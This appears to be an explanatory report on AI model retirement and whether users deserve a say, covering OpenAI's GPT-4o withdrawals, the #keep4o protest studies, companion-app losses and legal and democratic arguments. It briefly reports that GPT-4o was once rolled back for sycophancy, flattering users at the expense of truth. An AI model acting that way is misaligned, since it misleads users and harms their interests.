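# Should users of an AI model have a say in its replacement?

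## What is model replacement, and what would standing mean?

A large language model is a computer program that answers a user's request with text, and often with speech, images or code. How it answers depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its maker produces by training. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, release new models every few months and withdraw old ones. Model replacement here means any change after which users no longer get the model behaviour they had.

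Some of those users object. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December and that GPT-6.2 Sol would be the default, and users protested on X (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of the old model called the new one inferior. OpenAI made the decision itself, as providers do. Whether people who rely on a model should have a recognised say in such decisions depends on the kind of change and on what having a say means.

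### Hosted and downloaded models

ChatGPT and Claude are hosted, meaning that the models run on machines the provider owns or rents. Users don't have the weights, so they can use a model only as long as the provider keeps it running. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public list of withdrawals, "Requests to retired models fail," so a program that still calls an old model gets an error code.

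A developer cannot change or withdraw a copy of a model that someone has downloaded. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe them as meant for teams that want to run models on their own infrastructure or with a hosting company. Anyone who has saved the files can keep running the models for as long as the hardware lasts, even if OpenAI stops supporting them.

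An open licence gives users this protection only if they hold the weights themselves. A customer who rents gpt-oss-120b from a hosting company is in the same position as a user of any other hosted model. Hosts may round the model's numbers to save memory, which can affect how it behaves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Together AI discloses how coarsely it rounds them, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing this.

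### Four kinds of change

Retirement is the end of users' access to a named model. It normally follows deprecation, when the company announces that the model will be withdrawn on a later date. Caswell (2026) reported in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired models are almost never deleted, and Anthropic has committed to preserving weights long term. This affects what users could reasonably ask for, because bringing a model back then depends on cost and willingness. A model can also be retired from one service and remain available on another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to software developers. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own developer service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. In a chat app, retirement doesn't produce an error. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026,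 existing conversations continued on a newer model.

A silent update changes an AI system but keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall define it as a change that materially affects what users see, made without public disclosure. A provider can make such a change without altering the model's weights, for example by changing the safety filters, the tools the model may use, or the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Even a small edit can measurably affect performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, performance on one evaluation fell by 3%, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

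OpenAI announces many of the updates it makes under an old model name, such as a May 2026 revision that made GPT-5.5 Instant use fewer bullet points. It explains others only after the fact. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, and by mistake also cut it at a third, the setting for extended thinking. The release note that explains these changes and reports the repair of the third setting is dated 4 February, so users who had chosen extended thinking got less of it for three and a half weeks.

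Changing the default changes which model users get if they don't choose one. Even if the old model stays on the menu, most people use the default. ChatGPT's users largely ignored the menu for switching models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*. Claude Code provides better evidence, because Anthropic tried to counteract the effect. In March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. After users complained that the assistant felt less intelligent, Anthropic added start-up notices and a visible selector so that they could turn the effort back up. Most stayed on medium anyway, and the company restored the higher default in April.

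Routing sends a message to a different model from the one the user chose. Some routing manages capacity, as when OpenAI in March 2026 made a smaller model the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Other routing is for safety. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it would direct certain sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the person had first selected. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask, but a user who doesn't ask may notice only a change in tone.

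These changes often arrive together. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with the new model as ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o from the app. GPT-5's defining feature was what 9to5Mac called "automatic routing". A user who complained about "losing GPT-4o" that month could have meant any of these three changes.

### Snapshots, and who can hold on to one

Developers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They can often request a snapshot, a dated version that stays the same for as long as the provider offers it. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias for whichever version the provider currently prefers, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one version only. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software built on language models, lists relying on the alias as one of them,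 because behaviour can then change even though nobody has edited the code.

Abraham and Bucknall found that the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Developers care about such changes because they break products. In ordinary software, a team picks the version of each component, tests it, and moves to the next one when ready. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted models disrupt this process. It cites a 2023 measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, while the version name stayed the same.

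Users of a chat app rarely get the same option. All nine model providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offered dated or versioned names through their APIs. Seven of them also ran a chatbot, but none disclosed which snapshot it was running. OpenAI's API has a name, "chat-latest", that points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, but OpenAI's *Changelog* warns that the company will regularly update that model and recommends others for serious products. One name can also refer to different versions in the app and in developer tools. In August 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chat but not in its work and coding products, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

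The split probably exists because a business is buying a component and will leave if it stops working as expected without warning, while a chat subscriber is buying a service that the provider advertises as always improving. A chat user who moves to the API to find a favourite old model may not find it there. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew in 2025. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024.

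Nor is a snapshot permanent. OpenAI will shut down its last listed GPT-4o text snapshots on 14 January 2027. And the customer has to take the provider's word that a snapshot is what its name implies, since Abraham and Bucknall found no model provider that lets an outsider check. (Replicate, a hosting company, does label each version with a code computed from its contents, so such a check is feasible.)

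### Who decides today, and on what grounds

In all four cases, the provider decides. Its most concrete reason is limited computing capacity. A hosted model has to sit in the memory of expensive chips to answer promptly, however few people use it, and Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases." On the same page, Anthropic acknowledges that users who value a particular model must switch to another, that researchers lose the means to compare old models with new ones, and that retirement carries some risks for safety and for the welfare of the models. It hopes to make past models available again at some point.

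OpenAI most often gives simplicity as its reason for retiring models. An email to developers, which a forum member reposted as *Deprecation notice*, described a batch of API shutdowns in 2026 as a way to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". The company is ending two older voice modes in December 2026 because nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses the newer one, according to *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its release notes. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every extra model needs its own customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring.

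The usual evidence for this argument is low usage. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure is relevant, but a provider's own decisions help produce such figures. Once a model stops being the default, its usage will collapse whether or not people liked it, for the reason Claude Code's effort setting illustrates. A low number is good evidence that few people will notice a retirement, but much weaker evidence of how much those few will lose.

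Safety differs from other grounds for replacing a model because it can require speed. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, within a week of release, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Legal exposure is harder to trace because none of these announcements mentions it, though OpenAI's published notice periods for developers allow a faster timeline when "safety or compliance concerns" require one.

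Users already have influence. Anthropic restored the Claude Code default after complaints, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time in 2025 for the same reason. But this influence comes after the company has made the change, and it depends on how loudly users complain and how the company feels about the complaint.

### Two senses of standing

Legal standing is the right to bring a case. Federal courts in the United States, for instance, require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Someone who merely disapproves of what the defendant did lacks standing, however good their argument.

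Standing here means a recognised right to take part in a decision, which is separate from the right to sue over it. Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, for example, it must normally publish a draft and accept comments from anyone interested, including people who could never sue over the result. Conversely, a customer who had paid a year in advance for a named model might be able to sue for the money after the model was retired, but have had no say beforehand. Users with standing could expect a hearing before each replacement, and could point to a breach if they did not get one.

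The possible roles for users in the decision can be ordered from least to most binding on the provider.

1. Notice: the provider tells users before the change what will change and when.
2. Reasons: it also explains why, in enough detail for users to dispute the explanation.
3. Consultation: it asks users before it decides and considers their answers, but remains free to go ahead.
4. Remedy: users who lose out get something for it, such as a refund or legacy access (continued use of the old model after it has stopped being the default).
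5. Vote: users' ballots count towards the outcome under a rule that the provider has fixed in advance.
6. Veto: users, or a body acting for them, can stop the change.

A silent update fails at the first rung by definition. Remedy fits the order least neatly because a refund gives nobody any influence over the decision, but it ranks above consultation because it obliges the provider to spend something. A provider can also offer remedy without the lower rungs, and business customers sometimes get it now. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a switch that lets an organisation's administrator keep older models for a limited transition. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, organisations kept it in their custom-built assistants for seven more weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

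Most demands from protesting users fall below the top of the ladder. Wu collected posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o and found 27,560 that made at least one explicit demand. Some made several. About 46% wanted accountability, meaning disclosure, explanation or a response from the company, and 42% wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored. About 20% wanted more control over their own choice of model, including the ability to refuse a switch. This is closer to legacy access than to a veto, because it would not decide what everyone else gets. About 12% asked for a fairer transition and 1% for redress such as compensation. The percentages are rough because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it sorted the demands. People who post under a protest hashtag are also not typical users.

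A user can consistently want a weak form of standing and reject a stronger one. For example, a freelance translator who drafts contracts with GPT-5.6, and has learned over months where it goes wrong, might want a month's warning before the provider retires it. She could then run old jobs through the successor and find its new mistakes before a client does. She would oppose a veto because it would let strangers keep her on a model with a fault that the provider had already found and wanted to fix, and part of her subscription would pay for running it. A vote would appeal to her hardly more, since most voters would never have translated a contract.

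## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. By Wu's calculation, it stayed the default for 451 days, longer than any other model, not counting the one ChatGPT launched with. Appfigures, which tracks app revenue, estimated that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced the model.

Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ChatGPT's menu of models, with names such as o3 and o4-mini, was so confusing that many people stayed with the default, GPT-4o, rather than choosing a model. Over nearly fifteen months, some of them built their work around the way it responded, and some came to treat it as a friend.

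### Removal and return in August 2025

OpenAI designed GPT-5's automatic routing partly to get rid of that menu. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, without a notice period. Each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and anyone who reopened a conversation with GPT-4o got answers from GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

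Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users had lost a way of working and suspected GPT-5 of sending their requests to cheaper models. Others had lost something closer to a companion. One post with 10,000 upvotes accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history", and its writer credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression.

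Some users of Anthropic's models felt the same kind of attachment. On 2 August, five days before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral for the Claude 3 models. One speaker wondered aloud whether everything about themselves came from listening to Claude 3 Sonnet. The mourners grieved even though Anthropic had announced the retirement in May, two months before it cut off access. Advance notice helps people who need to move their work, but it probably does less for people who feel that they are losing someone.

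OpenAI agreed to restore GPT-4o about a day after withdrawing it. At noon Pacific time on 8 August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". (Platformer dates the decision to Sunday 10 August, but Willison had copied the Reddit message two days earlier.) In a separate post on X, Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their work.

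On 12 August, Altman announced on X that GPT-4o was back for all paying users and made a promise that later caused trouble: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." By "deprecate" he evidently meant remove. *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wanted to tell people when and how any retirement would happen, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans".

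Neither man said how many days' notice users would get or promised to hear from them before the company decided. People with free accounts did not get the model back. On the ladder from notice to veto, OpenAI had given paying users a remedy, legacy access, and had promised them notice next time.

### The second retirement

GPT-4o stayed on the menu for another six months. It was a contested period: OpenAI began routing some emotional conversations to other models, and lawsuits over users' suicides drew GPT-4o's safety into the argument. Some of the company's own staff wanted the model gone. On 6 November 2025 a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote on X that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", a remark that Wu preserves although its writer deleted it. ("Aligned" roughly means behaving as a model's makers and users would want.)

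OpenAI told developers first, announcing on 18 November that "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had, would stop working in mid-February. A spokesperson stressed that this applied only to the API and that the company had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. One user still protested on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, they argued that their companion, whom they had named Fénylépő, existed only under that API name, and that another version of GPT-4o or a similar model would be somebody else.

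On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which now let people choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth. It also said that nearly everyone had moved on, citing a figure of 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o. The announcement did not mention safety. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would be unhappy, writing, "We know that losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating for some users."

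Fifteen days' notice is hard to reconcile with the promise of "plenty of notice", which 9to5Mac quoted when it reported the retirement. OpenAI had a partial defence. Altman had said from the start that how long GPT-4o lasted would depend on usage, so anyone who relied on it had known since August that it might not last. But Turley had offered a standard of comparison, and OpenAI fell well short of it. Developers who used the same model through the API had 91 days' notice. Businesses on enterprise plans, which could keep GPT-4o in their custom assistants until 3 April, had 64. Individual subscribers lost the model four days before developers did, although OpenAI had warned developers ten weeks before it warned subscribers.

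Daily posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, above their high of the previous August, but OpenAI went ahead with it. In August, the company had removed the default model overnight, along with every alternative to GPT-5, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week. By February, it had given some warning, had successors that it considered warmer, and had a usage figure that made the number of people affected look small. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI gave in after the smaller wave of tagged posts but not the larger one. The count of posts on X also misses much of the anger in August, which was on Reddit.

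On 17 February OpenAI switched off "chatgpt-4o-latest" as planned. After that, an individual could no longer get the 2025 version of GPT-4o from OpenAI, because the company had never issued a dated snapshot of it. Three snapshots from 2024 remained in the API. OpenAI gave notice on 22 April that the oldest, from May 2024, would shut down on 23 October 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of API withdrawals. By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed that snapshot among pending shutdowns, so it almost certainly closed on schedule.

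OpenAI gave less notice for the last two, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would close in January 2027, only three months later. On the same web page, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes the discrepancy and adds that OpenAI's entry gave no reason for it. OpenAI had treated developers much better than chat users throughout, under a written policy, but this time it gave them half the notice stated in that policy.

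### What the protesters wrote

Two studies have examined the posts under #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made from 6 to 14 August 2025, a period that covers GPT-4o's first removal and its return. Two researchers read every post and marked each for ten kinds of dependence or attachment.

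About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool, with 6% doing both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote of the new model, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called the loss of GPT-4o without warning "a huge blow to business". Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, which is unsurprising because many people used the hashtag simply to be counted.

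Lai also examined why sadness and annoyance turned into a protest about rights. A program searched every post for words about losing a choice and, separately, for words about user rights, consent or a voice in decisions. This rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the rest, making it 1.85 times as common (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Language about friendship and grief appeared in 19.3% of the posts about lost choice and 13.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Lai interprets these results to mean that people used the language of rights because OpenAI had taken a choice away from them, and that attachment alone would not have had this effect.

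That is plausible, but the association between mentioning lost choice and using rights language depends on just 31 posts. Lai's percentages imply that only 83 of the 1,482 posts mentioned lost choice, and that 23 of those 83 used rights language. Sixteen of the 23 were among the 31 posts with strongly coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", a rate of 51.6%. Of the other 52 posts, 7 used rights language, or about 13%, which is slightly below the rate among posts that never mentioned choice.

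Lai describes the jump among the coercive posts as suggestive, not definitive. People who write "forced" are probably also more likely to write "rights", whatever OpenAI did. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of all the posts, so a few people's wording could affect the result. Data of this kind can show only that two kinds of wording occurred together, not that the loss of choice was a "key catalyst", as the study's abstract claims.

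In their posts, some users objected both to losing GPT-4o and to how OpenAI had withdrawn it. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and called this a basic right that OpenAI had taken away. Another compared the company to a tyrannical parent who pulls a child's plate away.

Wu's study is much larger and also covers the second retirement. It contains 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into them. Wu set aside posts that were too fragmentary to interpret. The table gives the full range of demands in the 27,560 posts that contained any.

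| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability: disclosure, explanation, a response | 46% |
| Access to GPT-4o kept or restored | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, including routing | 21% |
| More control for users over their choice of model | 20% |
| An end to stigmatising portrayals of users | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights or welfare of users or AI | 12% |
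| A fair transition: notice, time, an adequate substitute | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Redress such as compensation | 1% |

The shares overlap, and only 5,132 posts, fewer than one in five, asked for access alone. Restoring GPT-4o would have left some demands unmet in most of the others. The eulogy and roon's remark help explain the demand about stigma, since some users felt that OpenAI and its staff were mocking them. The preservation category includes requests that OpenAI release the model's weights.

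Only a small minority of the protesters wanted a fair transition, with notice, time and help with moving. This is awkward for anyone who sees better notice as the answer. One possible reason is that people who only need time to move, such as a freelance translator who wants a month to test a successor, have little cause to campaign under a hashtag that calls for keeping the model.

Of the 22,879 posts that explained why GPT-4o should stay, 37% cited trust or a relationship with the model, and 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that nothing else was equivalent. Only 11% cited the particular support that GPT-4o gave in work, study or daily life, or a shared history of working with it. The categories in the two studies don't match exactly, but in both, people cited a relationship at least twice as often as practical reliance.

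Nearly half of the posts that demanded a fair transition also said that there was no equivalent substitute. A longer notice period might only have postponed the problem for these users, because they saw no acceptable model to switch to.

Few protesters talked about going elsewhere. Only 2.3% of Wu's interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways of moving, and Lai also found few stories of migration. Lai explains this with a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that dissatisfied customers can either leave ("exit") or complain and try to change things ("voice"). Someone who believes that a companion exists only inside GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o exists only at OpenAI, cannot take the companion elsewhere and can only complain. Another explanation is that people who had switched to another service stopped posting #keep4o.

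Wu's figures describe people who joined a campaign on one platform, and the coding has not been fully checked. So far, one human researcher has recoded a sample of 200 posts, and only for the reasons people gave. The researcher's agreement with the majority label from five language models was moderate to good, ranging from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

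Without a similar test of the demands, a recount could change the order of the top two. Sorting errors are much less likely to explain the gap between 42% for access and 1% for redress. The protesters overwhelmingly wanted access to the model or an explanation of why they could not have it, and very few asked for money.

### Later retirements

OpenAI has kept retiring models, and the complaints have continued, but it has not repeated the overnight removal of August 2025. The table compares the notice it gave for GPT-4o with the notice for three later models.

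| What users lost | Announced | Ended or due to end | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Oldest GPT-4o snapshot in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
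| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| Last GPT-4o snapshots in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT | By 24 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 | About 4 weeks |

Chat users now seem to get about a month's notice before OpenAI removes a model. That is twice what GPT-4o's users had in 2026, but still far less than developers get. The protests may have led to the longer notice, since OpenAI's leaders promised notice in direct response to them, but the company has not said so. A month is only OpenAI's usual practice, and the company can vary it. When it announced the end of GPT-4.5 in May, it gave users 90 days' notice for o3, one of the other models it had removed and then restored in August 2025, so three months is evidently feasible in a chat app.

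The retirement of GPT-4.5 seems to have caused little protest, perhaps partly because few people could have grown attached to it. In August 2025 Altman had restored it only for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan because, he said, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. We can't tell from this case whether the 30 days' notice helped prevent protest.

The retirement of GPT-5.5 drew a stronger reaction. Jin's *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026) reported on 17 September that the model would leave ChatGPT on 14 October. In early October, 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Farewell, GPT-5.5", likened the retirement to a forced relocation. It described a surge of comments under OpenAI's announcement, which had thanked users and ended with a saluting emoji. The article's complaint that there was no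 buffer period is exaggerated, because the date had been public for more than two weeks. Its other complaint, that OpenAI offered no legacy access on any plan, was fair. The company was removing GPT-5.5 from the consumer app, the workplace version and its programming tool on the same day, less than six months after releasing it.

The grievance in that article was about cost and had little to do with companionship. GPT-5.5 was quick and economical, and newer models tend to use more computation on reasoning before they answer, so a forced move could raise users' costs. This is closer to the complaint of a business customer whose supplier discontinues a cheap part. OpenAI still retired the model on 14 October but left it available in the API, as Digital Matters noted.

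ChatGPT's voice feature has followed a similar pattern, with less public protest. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it assured users that voice would not change, because it ran on a separate model with a similar base. OpenAI's reason for ending two older voice modes in December 2026 is low use, much the same as one reason it gave for withdrawing GPT-4o.

The dispute over GPT-5.6 is still going on. As in August 2025, fans of the old model consider its successor worse, and Blake reported one user's reaction as "This is painful." This time, users have known the retirement date in advance. In October OpenAI told people who were losing GPT-5.5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Those who switched to GPT-5.6 Sol on the day GPT-5.5 was retired will have had it for only ten weeks when it is retired too.

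## Does losing a model give users a claim to be heard?

Users who lose a model normally get another one, which is often better by general measures. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides even when its successor is clearly more capable. Users might have a claim to be heard if they lose work they built around the model's behavior or a bond they formed with it.

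### Work built around a model

People who use a model for work learn what it does well, where it goes wrong and how to phrase a request. Developers write much of this knowledge into prompts, the instructions their programs send to the model. A prompt tuned to one model can fail on a better one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six families of models on judging whether a search result answered a query. Newer versions got some cases wrong that their predecessors had got right, and this happened most after major overhauls. But where the new version was a real improvement, going back to the old one turned more right answers into wrong ones than the upgrade had.

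Tursio, a software company, needed a couple of months to adapt its prompts when it first moved to a new model, and a couple of weeks once it had a procedure, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) estimates that commercial products face such a move about once a year.

The broadest evidence comes from *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown. Some applications had failed unnoticed, including a dog-breed identifier that had begun to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

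The 82% figure overstates the damage. Two coders read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to a product in use and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Most fixes were also small. Applications that only send prompts, 78% of the total, needed a median of six new lines of code, while those that had trained a retired model further on their own data needed nearly 700. But a developer can change a model's name in the code without checking whether the new model works as well, and only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned a set of tests that might be used to check.

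### Bonds with a companion

*Deletion, departure, death* (2024), the first detailed study of losing an AI companion, concerns Soulmate, an app in which people designed a companion and talked to it. Futurism reported that in late September 2023, after the company behind the app was sold, users learned it would shut down in about a week. Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine relationships at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown.

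*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study described a loss that was both emotional and technical, and that many called it a death, literally or as a metaphor. A man called Mike told Banks about his companion, Anne, "I hope she can come back" (Scientific American, *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*). Others were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Lai explains that how people coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Those who saw it as a portable character tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it existed only in Soulmate grieved for it. The study is good evidence of what such a loss can be like, but its 58 participants chose to write about their experience, so it can't show how common each reaction was.

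*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) uses more data and examines a different kind of loss. Replika is a companion app whose subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with their chatbots. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors, and Replika removed the feature worldwide without warning users. The companions remained, but they now answered advances with "let's change the subject".

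The researchers compared 3,072 posts from Replika's Reddit communities before the change with 9,721 after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, a fivefold rise in share from a very low base. This shows a change in what people posted and doesn't measure illness. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so many users were also reacting as dissatisfied customers.

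In a separate survey, 120 Replika users rated how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing a favourite app, but to mourn it more than any other product. Their expected mourning averaged 64 on a 100-point scale for Replika, compared with 75 for a pet. Replika's chief executive had helped post the survey in the company's official channels, so the respondents were probably unusually devoted.

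Two experiments asked users of companion apps to imagine an update and measured how much they expected to mourn. The average mourning score was 51 when the imagined companion turned cold, and about a quarter lower, at 39, when the company also let people return to the old version. With no change and no such offer, the score was 8. Users also expected to mourn more after an improvement than after no change. The score was 21 when the companion understood language better but was otherwise the same, compared with 14 when nothing changed. Participants were reacting to a paragraph of text, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves.

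In a later study, Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In the platforms' Reddit communities, language expressing anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief became more common immediately after a change. Reactions tended to be worse when the change cut off more of the relationship and when the company gave less help with the transition. The sample leans towards bad cases because, when a change left the companion accessible, the researchers included that change only if it had drawn a documented negative reaction.

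Losing a general assistant seems to hurt less, on average, than losing a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison in which users expressed more sadness after Replika's update than after ChatGPT's move to GPT-5, and talked more of having lost the companion entirely. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), found only 14 relevant studies. It found no basis for saying that disruptions cause clinical harm, since most reports of distress came from users' own accounts rather than diagnoses. Some people probably suffer badly when a company changes or withdraws a model, but nobody knows how many.

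### Should everyone affected have a say?

Suffering a loss does not by itself entitle anyone to take part in the decision that caused it. The broadest argument for such a right comes from democratic theory. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin considered who belongs in a democracy's electorate, a question that people can't settle by voting until they know who may vote. A leading answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake. Applied to AI models, the argument is:

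1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Replacing a model affects the interests of people who rely on it.
3. So people who rely on a model should have a say in its replacement.

The studies of loss support the second premise, but the first premise covers far more people than attached users, those for whom a successor is not an adequate substitute. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, because we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know which options are open and which one will win. Keeping an old model running takes up chips that could serve other customers, and subscribers who never use the model help to pay for it. Future users have an interest in a better default, and so does someone who never uses a chatbot but whose husband takes medical advice from one. If all these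 people had an equal say, attached users would be a tiny minority.

One way to repair the argument is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). This would give attached users more influence, since most people would lose little from a slightly worse default. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and users know their own losses best but have a reason to exaggerate them.

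Without an agreed measure, the principle justifies consultation at most, and only if the provider also consults the other people the change affects. It can't justify a vote limited to people who want to keep the old model. Wu also supports consultation for a practical reason, because users know how a model performs in their own circumstances, which a company's general tests can easily miss.

### Did the provider invite people to rely on the model?

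A second argument applies to fewer people and gives them a stronger claim.

1. Anyone who invites others to rely on something should take their reliance into account before withdrawing it.
2. AI providers invite people to rely on particular models.
3. So providers should take that reliance into account before they withdraw a model.

English courts already apply a similar principle to public bodies. If a public body has promised to consult people, or has regularly done so, they may have a "legitimate expectation" that it will consult them. In 1984 the House of Lords held that staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, would have been entitled to be consulted before the government banned them from belonging to trade unions, if national security had not justified acting without consultation.

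In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the US Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had arrived in the country as children. The Court ruled five to four, partly because the department had not considered how far people had built their studies, jobs and families around the programme. The department could still end DACA, but first it had to consider whether people had relied on the programme, how much that reliance mattered and whether other concerns outweighed it.

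These duties don't bind private companies. Courts impose them on governments because officials exercise public power, often over people who can't switch to another provider. OpenAI sells a service, and companies like it warn in their terms that the service may change. On this view, users who rely on a model do so at their own risk, whether or not they read the warning.

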